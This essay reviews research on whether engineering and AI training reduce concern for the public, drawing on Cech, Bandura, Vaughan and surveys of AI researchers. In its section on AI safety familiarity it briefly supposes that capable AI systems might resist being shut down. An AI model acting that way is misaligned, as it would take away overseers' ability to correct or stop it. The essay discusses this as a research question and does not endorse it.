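Comparisons between majors usually find that engineers care less about social causes. Howland and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Astin, in which engineering graduates were more pessimistic than graduates in other fields about their ability to change society. They also cite Sax and colleagues, who found in 2000 that engineering students were less committed to social action than their peers. Computing students seem similar. *Social responsibility attitudes among undergraduate computer science students* (Kreth, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) found lower levels of social responsibility among computer science undergraduates than among students overall.

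We can't tell from any of these gaps what engineering education does to people. If engineers care less than nurses at graduation, engineering school may have made them care less, or people who want to help others directly may choose nursing in the first place.

In Howland and colleagues' first survey, students already ranked social considerations last in the first weeks of their first semester, before their professors had much chance to influence them. They may have picked up this view of engineering from high school, their parents or the way colleges advertise the degree.

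Differences within engineering also suggest that different people choose different majors and then become somewhat more alike. Canney and Bielefeldt found that environmental engineering students had the most positive attitudes toward social responsibility, followed by civil and then mechanical engineers. These differences were largest among first-year students, whereas we would expect them to be largest among seniors if the programs had created them. Women also scored higher than men overall, and that gap was generally smaller among seniors and graduate students. These comparisons between years mostly involve different students, though, which weakens the evidence.

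Selection can also happen when students leave engineering. In Bielefeldt's 2011 cohort, which had the largest gap in departures, students with a strong sense of social responsibility made up 27% of those who started and 22% of those who stayed. Across all four of her cohorts, their share fell from 28% to 26%. Departures on this scale would barely change a class average, but they would matter to a program trying to keep those students.

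Students who left engineering had mixed motives. In the small interview study that Bielefeldt describes, researchers spoke to nine students who had switched out. Wanting to help people was the primary reason for one of them and among the main reasons for three more. All of them also had other complaints, such as dull courses, unsupportive professors or an internship they disliked.

Selection probably explains a good part of the difference between engineering students and other students. The education appears to have a smaller effect that varies from place to place. To measure this effect properly, researchers would have to follow engineering students and similar students in other majors from before college to graduation. The Georgia Tech panel has only about 50 students outside engineering, which is too few for a good comparison.

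### Studies still under way

Most of this evidence comes from the United States. Clancy and Zhu (2022), in *Exploring the Relations between Ethical Reasoning and Moral Intuitions*, described a five-year project to survey engineering students annually at the Colorado School of Mines, the University of Pittsburgh, Delft in the Netherlands and Shanghai Jiao Tong in China. The first wave had 454 first-year students, 341 of them American. It measured how students reason about ethical dilemmas and how much weight they give to values such as care, fairness and loyalty. In this wave, American students who cared more about fairness tended to reason more from universal principles, but Chinese students did not. The tests don't measure how much students care about the public, so even the later waves may provide little evidence about disengagement.

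In a related paper, *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, Frye and Streiner (2026) put Cech's three career questions to 1,675 first-year students in the same three countries between 2021 and 2024. American students gave the highest ratings on all three, followed by Chinese and then Dutch students. Women rated professional and ethical responsibilities higher than men did, but the other two questions showed no significant gender difference. Students who had encountered ethics as part of another course also gave higher ratings on all three questions. This may be because students who already cared remembered those lessons better, which is also a possible problem with Cech's ratings of emphasis. Because Frye and Streiner surveyed only first-year students, their results are a baseline and can't show whether attitudes decline later.

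Wilson and Bowen (2025) propose the most direct test of Cech's finding in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*. They plan to survey engineering students at five California State University campuses (Los Angeles, Long Beach, Northridge, San Francisco and Pomona) every year from fall 2025, using Cech's own questions and the same type of regression. About 20% of the university system's students are white, and half of its undergraduates receive Pell grants, federal aid for students from low-income families. Wilson and Bowen cite work by Garibay and others suggesting that students of color in science and engineering place more value on working for social change than white students do. A decline among these students would therefore make Cech's result look much more general.

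The design has some problems. Wilson and Bowen don't say whether they will match each student's answers from year to year, as a panel study requires. Like the earlier studies, their plan lacks a comparison group outside engineering. They will also give students a summary of their college's ties to military contractors and ask what they think of it. Reading this every year may make students more concerned about the uses of engineering, or more tired of being asked, and either reaction could affect their later answers to Cech's questions.

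Wilson and Bowen's next paper, *A Critical Discussion of Student Ethical Responsibility and University Militarism* (2026), contains no survey results. They argue that universities encourage disengagement by presenting weapons companies as ordinary employers, and they cite the decline Cech found as support without mentioning Howland and colleagues. Students who entered in fall 2025 won't reach their fourth year until fall 2028, so a full comparison with Cech's figures can't be made before then.

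## How disengagement works: the proposed explanations and their tests

Surveys of students can show whether concern for the public falls, but not why. Cech blames beliefs that students absorb from engineering culture. Psychologists have studied how people in any line of work excuse harm or fail to notice it, while historians and sociologists have looked at the organizations engineers work for. Which explanation is right matters in practice, because a new curriculum won't help much if disengagement starts on the job.

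### Three beliefs in engineering culture

Cech traces disengagement to three beliefs. *Depoliticization* is the belief that engineers can and should keep social and political questions out of technical work. *Technical/social dualism* is the belief that technical matters are separate from social ones and are the real engineering. *Meritocracy* is the belief that people succeed through talent and hard work, so those who fail mostly have themselves to blame.

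An engineering course can drop the dualism between the technical and the social and still be depoliticized. *Integrating Social Justice and Political Engagement into Engineering* argues that teaching engineering as both social and technical doesn't always lead students to engage with social justice. For example, students designing a village water pump might ask residents how heavy a handle they can work without asking who controls the well.

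In *The (Mis)Framing of Social Justice*, Cech (2013) describes a talk on affirmative action she gave as an undergraduate in an engineering ethics course. A classmate scoffed that poor people are poor because they are "lazy and stupid", and most of the class laughed and nodded. Cech argues that depoliticization and meritocracy reinforce each other in exchanges like this. A student who brings up inequality is told that it isn't an engineering topic and, if she gets past that, that the inequality is fair.

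Belief in meritocracy could explain indifference to inequality, but it explains indifference to safety poorly. Someone who thinks the poor deserve their poverty can still want bridges to be safe. The belief is also common outside engineering. By Cech's account, it is the most prominent explanation of inequality in the United States, and many students probably hold it before college. So it can't explain why engineers differ from other people, unless engineering teaches it more strongly or attracts more people who already hold it. Cech mentions the second possibility in a footnote and sets it aside.

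Some good fieldwork supports the dualism explanation. For *‘Nuts and Bolts and People’*, Faulkner (2007) shadowed six engineers over five weeks in two UK offices of a building design consultancy. Engineers commonly told her that the biggest surprise of their first job was how little time they spent on "real" engineering, by which they typically meant calculations and drawings. At any moment, at least half the engineers in these offices were talking on the phone or to colleagues. They had to work things out with architects, clients and contractors, and even whether a design was feasible depended on money as well as physics.

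Faulkner's engineers separated calculation from dealing with people, which is different from separating it from public welfare. An engineer can deal well with clients and never think about the neighbors who will lose their daylight. But when these engineers said that a building "works", they meant that it stands up and that people are happy to use it, so their idea of engineering included at least the occupants.

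None of this shows that the three beliefs reduce concern. Cech's regressions included students' ratings of how much their programs emphasized ethics, but did not measure whether the students held any of the beliefs. The pattern may not be unique to engineering, since Blasco (2021), in *We're Just Geeks*, found that business students also used their specialisms to disclaim responsibility.

Cech adds that engineers can keep these beliefs alive without holding them, by not raising social questions where doing so might seem odd. This makes the theory harder to refute, because students could care as much as ever, as Howland and her colleagues found, and still not raise social questions in class. Researchers could check by asking students what they think and what they assume their classmates think. If most students privately consider social questions part of engineering but assume that the others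 don't, silence is keeping the culture going. Cech also thinks that most students come to hold the beliefs, in which case their private answers should shift during college.

### What an ordinary problem set could teach

Cech told PE Magazine that students get problems to solve with little or no attention to the wider context. *Depoliticization and the Structure of Engineering Education* describes typical assignments as specifying the size, shape and function of a design but giving little information about who will use it.

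Suppose a steel beam 6 meters long carries a load of 12 kilonewtons per meter, and students must find the lightest standard beam that keeps the stress below 160 megapascals. They calculate a maximum bending moment of 54 kilonewton-meters. Dividing this by the allowed stress gives a required section modulus, a measure of how well the beam's shape resists bending, of about 338 cubic centimeters. They then look up the lightest beam with at least that section modulus. Nothing in the assignment indicates whether the beam holds up a warehouse roof or a school balcony.

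A student who solves hundreds of problems like this could pick up all three beliefs without anyone stating them. She never loses points for ignoring the people under the beam, so they seem irrelevant. All the points are for calculation, so calculation seems to be the real engineering. Since everyone gets the same problem and the best solver gets the best grade, success seems to come from talent and effort.

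The problem does account for the public, through its stress limit of 160 megapascals. Ordinary structural steel can take considerably more before it permanently deforms. A standards committee set that margin by deciding how much risk to accept on behalf of the people underneath the structure, but students receive the result as a given number.

Still, leaving users out of a problem is a sensible way to learn how beams bend. Whether students mistake such exercises for a picture of the job is an empirical question, and it would help to compare them with mathematics students, whose problem sets usually have even less context. If stripped-down problems lower concern for public welfare, mathematics students' concern should fall at least as much as engineering students'. If only engineering students' concern falls, the cause is more likely to be something they learn about their profession.

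### Bandura's eight mechanisms

Albert Bandura's theory applies to everyone, not just engineers. He argues that people mostly keep to their moral standards because they expect to blame themselves if they don't. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes eight ways people switch off that self-blame.

Suppose an engineer testing a cheap space heater finds that its automatic shut-off sometimes fails when a blanket covers it. A better part would cost two dollars and delay the launch until after winter. She believes hiding a fire hazard is wrong, but she wants to make the launch date, so she leaves the failures out of her report and signs it.

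| Mechanism | How it works | What she might tell herself |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Seeing the act as serving a worthy purpose | "Poor families need a heater they can afford this winter." |
| Euphemistic labeling | Giving the act a harmless name | "I'm just simplifying the report." |
| Advantageous comparison | Setting the act beside something worse | "Our competitor's heater has no shut-off at all." |
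| Displacement of responsibility | Attributing the act to an authority or to pressure from others | "My manager set the launch date." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreading the blame over a group | "Six of us reviewed this heater, and I only tested one part." |
| Distortion of consequences | Ignoring, minimizing or disbelieving the harm | "The blanket would probably just scorch." |
| Dehumanization | Denying that the victims have human qualities | "They live like animals anyway." |
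| Attribution of blame | Blaming the victims or the circumstances | "Anyone who covers a heater is asking for a fire." |

Most of these would sound normal in an office. Dehumanization seems the least likely, because she will never meet the buyers and can ignore them without despising them. But when Bandura and his colleagues studied 799 Italian schoolchildren, moral justification and blaming or dehumanizing the victim seemed to contribute most to bad behavior. The children's bad behavior was mostly fighting, insults and theft, so the ranking may be quite different for engineers.

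Some of the excuses could also be true. The manager did set the launch date, and a cheap heater might prevent more deaths from cold than it causes by fire. In *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, Dahl and Waltzer (2018) explain that in Bandura's theory people first decide what they want to do and then delude themselves into seeing it as permissible. An engineer who honestly weighs the deaths from cold against the deaths from fire and concludes that the heater should go on sale hasn't morally disengaged, even if she is wrong.

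Researchers could test whether the wish or the excuse comes first by showing the same test results to engineers who would lose a bonus if the launch were delayed and to engineers who wouldn't. If mainly the engineers with a bonus at stake accept the excuses, the wish probably came first.

Moral disengagement seems to go with misconduct at work. Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, developed a measure of it for adults to study its influence on a broad range of unethical behavior in organizations. *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons*, a study of 281 professional engineers, reports a significant link between moral disengagement and unethical acts that benefit the employer. But this link doesn't show which came first, because someone who has already cut corners for her company has a good reason to find excuses for doing so convincing.

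### What changed among engineering students

Kim, Jesiek and Howland (2021) tested the eight mechanisms separately on 274 students from the four-university project in which overall moral disengagement stayed flat. Howland and colleagues report that displacement of responsibility rose during college, while diffusion of responsibility and attribution of blame fell.

The survey's displacement questions ask whether we can blame people who behave aggressively because they live under bad conditions, people who do something under pressure, and people who misbehave because their friends pressured them. None of these questions mentions managers or any other authority, so the answers don't show that engineering students learn to shift responsibility to their managers. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's version, the *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement Scale*, has a fourth question about a professor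 who doesn't discipline cheaters, but the engineering students didn't see it. A student could excuse the three groups in their survey out of sympathy for people in difficult circumstances.

The questions on attribution of blame include whether mistreated people have usually done something to deserve it. A student who came to see behavior as a product of circumstances would be more forgiving of people under pressure and less inclined to blame victims, so this one change of outlook could have raised one score and lowered the other. That outlook would also be roughly the opposite of the meritocratic belief that Cech thinks engineering programs pass on.

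The fall in diffusion of responsibility is more relevant to engineering, because most of these students will go on to work on small parts of large products. One question used to measure it is whether someone who played a minor role deserves blame for harm a group caused. On the whole, the students became less willing to accept a minor role as an excuse.

These results rest on only three questions per mechanism. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant even if nothing has changed, although three significant results are more than chance would normally produce. Bandura and his colleagues also found that the children's answers to their original 32 questions formed a single factor, so they added the answers together instead of scoring each mechanism separately. If engineering students answer similarly,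 the eight subscales may not measure eight different things.

### When the ethical question drops out of view

Bandura's theory assumes that the heater engineer notices she is about to do something wrong. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who study ethics in organizations, described another possibility in *Ethical Fading* (2004). In ethical fading, people stop noticing the moral side of a choice and treat the decision as purely a matter of business or engineering.

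Suppose the heater company tolerates one shut-off failure per thousand tests, and the engineer measures 0.8. She compares the two numbers and writes "pass". She doesn't need an excuse, because it never occurred to her that she was deciding how much fire risk to impose on strangers. Tenbrunsel and Messick argue that euphemisms make fading more likely, and that repetition does too, since people rarely re-examine a decision that differs only slightly from the last one.

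Participants in a 1999 experiment played manufacturers who had agreed to limit their pollution. Some faced a small chance of a small fine if they broke the agreement. They broke it more often than those who faced no fine, and were more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. The weak penalty seems to have led them to treat the fine as the cost of breaking the agreement, rather than feel bound by their promise.

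Engineers may be especially prone to fading, because much of their training teaches them to turn messy situations into problems with numerical answers. *Design Students Framing and "Solving" Ethical Quandaries as "Engineering" Problems* (2026) discusses students who responded to ethical questions in this way. Sometimes this is the right response. A dangerous shut-off is an engineering problem, and fixing it protects people more reliably than worrying about it. But designing a better part wouldn't answer a question like whether schools should track children's emotions.

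### Many hands

A team can also do harm that none of its members noticed or could have prevented alone. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. So many people contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for it. Thompson still held individuals responsible for their own contributions, and rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming everyone equally.

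This is different from diffusion of responsibility, which is a feeling that may be mistaken. Suppose the heater company's buyer switches to a cheaper spring with the same rating, a designer moves a vent by a centimeter, and a tester follows a standard that doesn't involve blankets. Each step is reasonable, but together they produce a heater that catches fire. Even if all three felt deeply responsible afterwards, it would still be unclear who should have done what.

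The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware safety locks used in earlier models, tested the machine poorly and responded badly to reports of accidents.

*AI virtues* (Hagendorff, 2020) similarly argues that AI's complexity can spread responsibility so widely that individuals detach themselves from moral obligations. It proposes cultivating responsibility as a character trait in the people who build AI. That would help against diffusion of responsibility, but it probably isn't enough to solve the problem of many hands. The buyer, the designer and the tester could all be conscientious and still not know what the others had changed, so someone also needs to have the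 job of checking the whole heater.

### Engineers as employees

The explanations so far concern how engineers think. In *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971), the historian Edwin Layton looked instead at who employed them. American engineers wanted to be independent professionals like doctors, but most of them worked for large companies, and a successful career usually led into management. Business-minded engineers had great influence over the professional societies. In the early twentieth century, reformers such as Morris Cooke tried to turn these societies toward public service and weaken the electric utilities' hold on them, but by Layton's account the reformers largely failed.

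The 1912 electrical engineers' code put the employer's or client's interest first, which fits Layton's account well. An engineer in the position he describes could care a great deal about the public and still do nothing, because the person who would hear her objection also decides whether she gets promoted. If Layton is right, engineers with less to lose, such as those who could easily find another job, should object more often.

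In the study of 281 engineers, identifying strongly with an employer did not by itself predict unethical acts on its behalf. This is only weak evidence against Layton, since an engineer can need her salary without feeling loyal to her company.

The students Howland and her colleagues studied offer a chance to test his account. By the end of college, more of them rejected the idea that an engineer's first duty is to the employer, but most hadn't yet depended on one for a living. *Exploring Perceptions of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Engineering Students and Professionals* (Jesiek, Claussen and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up that surveys the same people now that most of them have jobs or are in graduate school. If dependence on an employer matters, the shift should shrink or reverse among those with jobs.

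Employers may also influence students before graduation. The same team interviewed 33 seniors, and more than two thirds described learning something relevant to ethics in internships or similar jobs. Work experience seemed especially important for their informal learning about engineering ethics. Jesiek and his colleagues note that much of this learning was consistent with professional codes, so a job doesn't necessarily teach engineers to disengage.

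### Challenger and accepted deviations

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the engineers and managers involved in the *Challenger* launch weren't indifferent to safety and mostly followed the rules. She rejects the simpler account, in which managers overruled engineers who cared, after studying how both groups had judged the booster joints over the years before the accident.

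The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, on the second shuttle flight in 1981, engineers investigated, calculated that the rings could lose more material and still seal, and noted that each joint had a backup ring. They classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on later flights no longer surprised them, and when it got worse, they judged it against what they had already accepted. Each decision went through formal reviews. Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*.

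It also shaped the meeting on the night before the launch. The engineers' best evidence for waiting was serious damage on a flight at 53°F. But there had also been damage on a flight at 75°F, and they couldn't produce numbers showing exactly how cold was too cold. Managers held them to the standard of proof that the engineers had met when they argued that it was safe to fly. This is a little like the technical/social dualism, in that a worry without numbers didn't count as proper engineering, although here the worry was technical, about a piece of rubber, rather than social.

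Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in a July 1985 memo that a failure could kill people. Vaughan's account is more convincing about the years before the accident than about the last few hours. Habit may explain why managers demanded so much proof, but the engineers were asking for a delay, and a mistaken delay would have done much less harm than a mistaken launch. The customer's pressure on Thiokol to reconsider helps explain why nobody considered this difference enough.

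If Vaughan is broadly right, concern about safety is not much protection, because conscientious people who examine each flight carefully could still come to accept a danger they would have rejected if they had met it all at once.

### Should engineers leave social choices to others?

All these explanations treat disengagement as a fault. But perhaps engineers should build things well and leave the social choices to legislatures, regulators and voters. The engineer and author Samuel Florman defended a version of this view in the 1970s. He argued that engineers' consciences are a poor substitute for laws, because engineers disagree about what is good for the public as much as anyone else.

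There are good arguments for this division of moral labor. If a town votes for a bridge and its engineer thinks the money should have gone to buses, she has no special right to delay the work. She wasn't elected, and her training covers loads and materials, not transport policy. The public also needs to rely on her work without wondering whether she has secretly designed it to serve a political cause.

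One reply is that public bodies can't decide about dangers they don't know about. The heater engineer may be the only person who has seen the shut-off fail. The division can still work, but only if engineers tell legislators what they need to know to make the choice, even when an employer would prefer silence.

A more serious reply is that engineers make social choices whether they want to or not. Cech points out that putting speed, size or cost ahead of quality or sustainability is already a social and political choice. No law specifies every part of a heater. Where the law leaves a choice open, somebody at the company decides how much fire risk is worth two dollars, so the engineer can't honestly claim that a legislature made the decision. Her own values shouldn't necessarily settle it, though. She could ask users, follow a published standard or get an outside review.

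The main weakness of the argument "That's for society to decide" in practice is that it depends on some public body actually deciding. If no regulator covers the product, or the company has lobbied to keep the rules weak, leaving the choice to society means leaving it to the employer.

So the same sentence can express either a reasonable division of labor or displacement of responsibility, and an engineer's words alone aren't enough to tell which. It helps more to check whether she passes on what she knows and whether she can name the body that will decide. Her answer may also depend on more than reasoning. *How engineering students think about the roles and responsibilities of engineers*, which draws on interviews with two undergraduates, argues for including emotion and identity in models of how students think about these questions. A student who sees herself as a builder of clever machines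 might find the division of labor attractive whatever its merits.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Many of these explanations can be true at once. Problem sets that leave out people could train engineers to pay attention in ways that make ethical fading more likely. Depoliticization gives engineers who still feel uneasy the excuse that the matter isn't engineering. When an organization normalizes a defect over several years, the ethical question can fade for everyone involved, while the problem of many hands makes it hard to tell who should have raised it.

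Cech and Layton disagree about whether education or employment is the main cause of disengagement, though both may be partly right. If education matters most, graduates of different programs should behave differently at the same company, whereas if employment matters most, graduates of the same program should come to behave differently at different companies. These comparisons are hard to interpret because engineers choose their employers, and those who care about the public may avoid certain firms. A more informative study would follow engineers who stay in their jobs when a new owner changes how the company treats objections.

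Moral disengagement and ethical fading are competing explanations for a single decision, because people can't excuse something they haven't noticed. Researchers could give engineers the heater's test results and ask them to list everything that matters before they decide. If fading is the problem, many lists won't mention fire, and reminding those engineers of it should change their decisions. If moral disengagement is the problem, the lists will include fire, followed by reasons it doesn't count.

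Vaughan's explanation competes most directly with the idea that engineers don't care, and a similar experiment could test it. One group of engineers would see five years of steadily worsening test results one at a time and decide after each whether to keep selling the product. Another would see the whole record at once. Indifferent engineers should keep selling it in either case. If the engineers who saw the results one by one accept the final level of damage and the others don't, the sequence of small decisions caused the difference.

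## What surveys of AI researchers show

The main surveys of AI researchers are cross-sectional, so they can't show that training made anyone care less about the public. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, called for panel studies to track how researchers' attitudes change. Some of their 2019 respondents had also answered a 2016 survey, but the team compared only the two surveys' overall results on the importance of safety research. Even a panel of published researchers would start too late to test Cech's claim about education, since most of its members would already have their degrees.

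Most researchers who respond to these surveys express concern about AI's effects, and most think its creators should be held accountable for them. There is much less evidence about what the researchers themselves would do.

### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports probably the largest survey of AI researchers, run from University College London. The team used an online archive of research papers to find people who had written AI papers since 2020, and emailed 99,516 of them in June and July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but only 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 (4.3%).

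A researcher with no interest in AI's social effects will probably delete an email asking about them, so the survey may well make the field look more engaged than it is. But not everyone who ignores a survey is indifferent. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't answer an invitation to a different survey of AI researchers. She told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that she generally doesn't respond to strangers' emails asking her for more work.

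Of the researchers who answered UCL's survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) breaks this down into 54% who saw more benefits and 33% who saw the two as roughly equal. Another 9% saw more risks, compared with 28% of the UK public in a 2023 government survey.

Researchers can expect AI to do more good than harm and still take the harm seriously, so optimism isn't the same as disengagement. When UCL offered a list of possible harms, 77% of researchers chose misinformation, 65% chose the use of personal data without consent and 59% chose cybercrime. The public also chose these three most often. A large majority of researchers also worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others.

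Researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their views about AI's impact on different groups in society did not differ significantly. If working for a company makes people disengage, as Layton's history of engineers might suggest, we would expect a gap on that question too. However, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organizations, and the most guarded company researchers may not have answered.

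### Who should be responsible

Two thirds of the researchers agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for the systems' real-world impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected less agreement and interpret the result as a sign that researchers want to take responsibility.

That interpretation goes a little too far, because the statement is about "the people who create AI systems", and many respondents may not count themselves among them. The sample includes theorists, scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. A university researcher could agree with the statement while thinking of OpenAI or Google. Surveys could better test whether researchers accept responsibility by asking about their own work, for example whether they would be partly to blame if a company used their published method to build a harmful product.

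The answers about training data are more convincing, because restrictions on data would make many researchers' own work harder. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among researchers in industry, 43% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators, close to the 47% in universities.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that the public and AI researchers have different views on who should be responsible for keeping AI use safe. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a survey of more than 4,000 British adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 41% chose an independent regulator. Researchers who disagree with that 41% aren't necessarily disengaged, because they may think developers should carry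 the responsibility rather than wanting to leave it to users.

YouGov asked Britons who would be most to blame if an AI system went rogue. In every age group, 55% to 58% named the AI company and 10% to 21% named individual researchers or engineers. A researcher who says safety is mainly the company's job is therefore close to public opinion, although the ACM's code of ethics sets a higher standard.

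### Worries about what other people do with AI

The finding closest to disengagement comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, placing some answers in two or three. Nearly a quarter of the answers were about people using AI maliciously, wrongly, too much or without thinking. They point out that this is a familiar way of talking about technology, which treats the uses as the problem and the technology and its creators as neutral. They see some evidence of a division of moral labor, with scientists responsible for research and society for what people do with it.

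They also give evidence against this reading. Many researchers worried about AI itself or the people who make it, and the two groups of worries are closer in size than the "nearly a quarter" figure suggests.

| How people use AI | Share of answers | AI itself and its makers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Hype | 5.1% |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Poor performance | 4.0% |
| Overuse | 3.3% | Concentration of power | 3.9% |
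| Uncritical use | 3.0% | "Black box" models | 3.8% |
| | | Profit motive | 3.2% |
| | | Training data | 1.1% |
| **Sum** | **26.8%** | **Sum** | **21.1%** |

(The sums count some answers more than once, which is why the first is higher than "nearly a quarter".)

The right-hand column contains only the categories that O'Donovan and colleagues name as examples. Adding bias in AI systems (4.5%) and criticism of big technology companies (2.1%), which also concern how AI is made, brings its total to 27.7%, more than the other column's. So the survey doesn't show that researchers mostly locate the problem outside the lab.

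The categories on the left are also less clear than they look. One answer filed under malicious use blamed "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", and some of those corporations presumably build AI. Karanam, the project's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents who mentioned misuse described a specific case. She warns that the word "misuse" can hide who is responsible.

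People with either attitude can worry about misuse. A developer who fears criminals will use a model might build safeguards or conclude that stopping criminals is a job for the police. The survey had no question about what researchers had done about their worries.

Other findings in the 2025 report fit the division of moral labor better. Researchers wanted the public involved downstream rather than upstream, which would mean asking people how to use a technology after others have decided what to build. They also wanted AI to reflect human values but paid little attention to social science research. This looks a lot like the technical/social dualism that Cech describes in engineering.

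Half of the researchers (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match or beat people at most tasks, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. A belief in inevitability could be an excuse, since there is little point in refusing to build something that will arrive anyway. Those who held it were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. But they were hardly indifferent to the consequences, as they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI inevitable).

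Researchers' demographics may affect which problems they notice. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% versus 4%), and 81% of respondents were men. The all-white lab that built the face-recognition tool may have overlooked problems for a similar reason.

### Other surveys of concern

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues, who consider this one of the more robust surveys, report that the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% were positive about AI, compared with 4.4% of the public. Only 0.2% of the scientists, about five people, were indifferent.

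So almost all AI scientists have views about what AI will do to society. But Bao and colleagues grouped people by how they judge the technology, and a scientist who sees high risks may still think someone else should deal with them. Their survey also had a response rate of only 8%.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 1,013 AI experts and the American public. The experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. In a smaller survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 77% of the 475 respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

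Experts' support for regulation is some evidence against disengagement, because regulation would constrain their own field. But they may also support it to hand the problem to someone else, as in Florman's argument that engineers should leave social choices to lawmakers. We would need to know whether these experts also tell regulators about the risks they see.

### Whether researchers know the safety arguments

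Someone can care about the public and still not recognize a hazard. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. For scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people, this was 58%. For instrumental convergence, it was 63%. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being shut down. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

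Researchers can know about hazards without knowing these terms. Someone could spend years reducing errors in medical AI without coming across "instrumental convergence". But if more capable systems do start to resist being shut down, people who have never thought about the possibility may be slower to notice.

Field found that people less familiar with AI safety concepts tended to worry less about catastrophe, and suggests that skepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. The evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one explains only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the risks far-fetched have little reason to read about them. The sample included safety researchers from the fellowship that funded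 the study, who knew the terms and were more worried.

Field also ran a small experiment that counts against the idea that the main problem is a simple lack of exposure. Participants read one of four articles, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Their views hardly changed, whichever article they read. A short article may be too little to change anyone's mind, but if the idea were right, we might expect the warnings to have some effect.

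77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Participants' familiarity with the safety concepts was almost unrelated to whether they thought researchers should be concerned. So participants could accept a general duty to worry about catastrophe without knowing much about how safety researchers think it might happen.

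### What researchers said they would refuse to do

Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring action. In the autumn of 2019, three years before ChatGPT, they surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Far fewer strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies (20%) or military logistics (6%).

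Among researchers who opposed lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on them if their own organization took them on, 42% would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% would do nothing. Of everyone surveyed, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% would speak out in the media or online.

These answers are the clearest evidence that researchers see some uses of AI as their concern. But they are predictions about a situation that most respondents had probably never faced, and saying you would resign is easier than giving up an income. Events at Google the year before offer some reassurance. About 3,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to supply computer vision to the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But signing a petition with thousands of colleagues takes less courage than resigning, so this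 doesn't show whether the 31% figure is realistic.

Problems with weapons are also unusually easy to recognize, because everyone knows what weapons are for. Most harms from AI are more like the faulty space heater, where nobody on the team sets out to hurt anyone. For these harms, a more useful question from Zhang and colleagues is whether research institutions should have a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethical implications of work before publishing it. A majority agreed, but less firmly (20% strongly and 39% somewhat).

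### The dispute over extinction risk

Only 3.4% of the answers to UCL's open question were about existential risk, a category that covers human extinction and other catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety. Karanam goes further, writing in a subtitle that the survey suggests AI researchers aren't concerned about the existential threat.

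The survey asked respondents only for their greatest worry, so it can't show whether they also worry about other risks. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group was worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Even if we add alignment and control, advanced AI, loss of human agency and unspecified safety fears, only a small minority, at most 12%, named any of these as their greatest worry.

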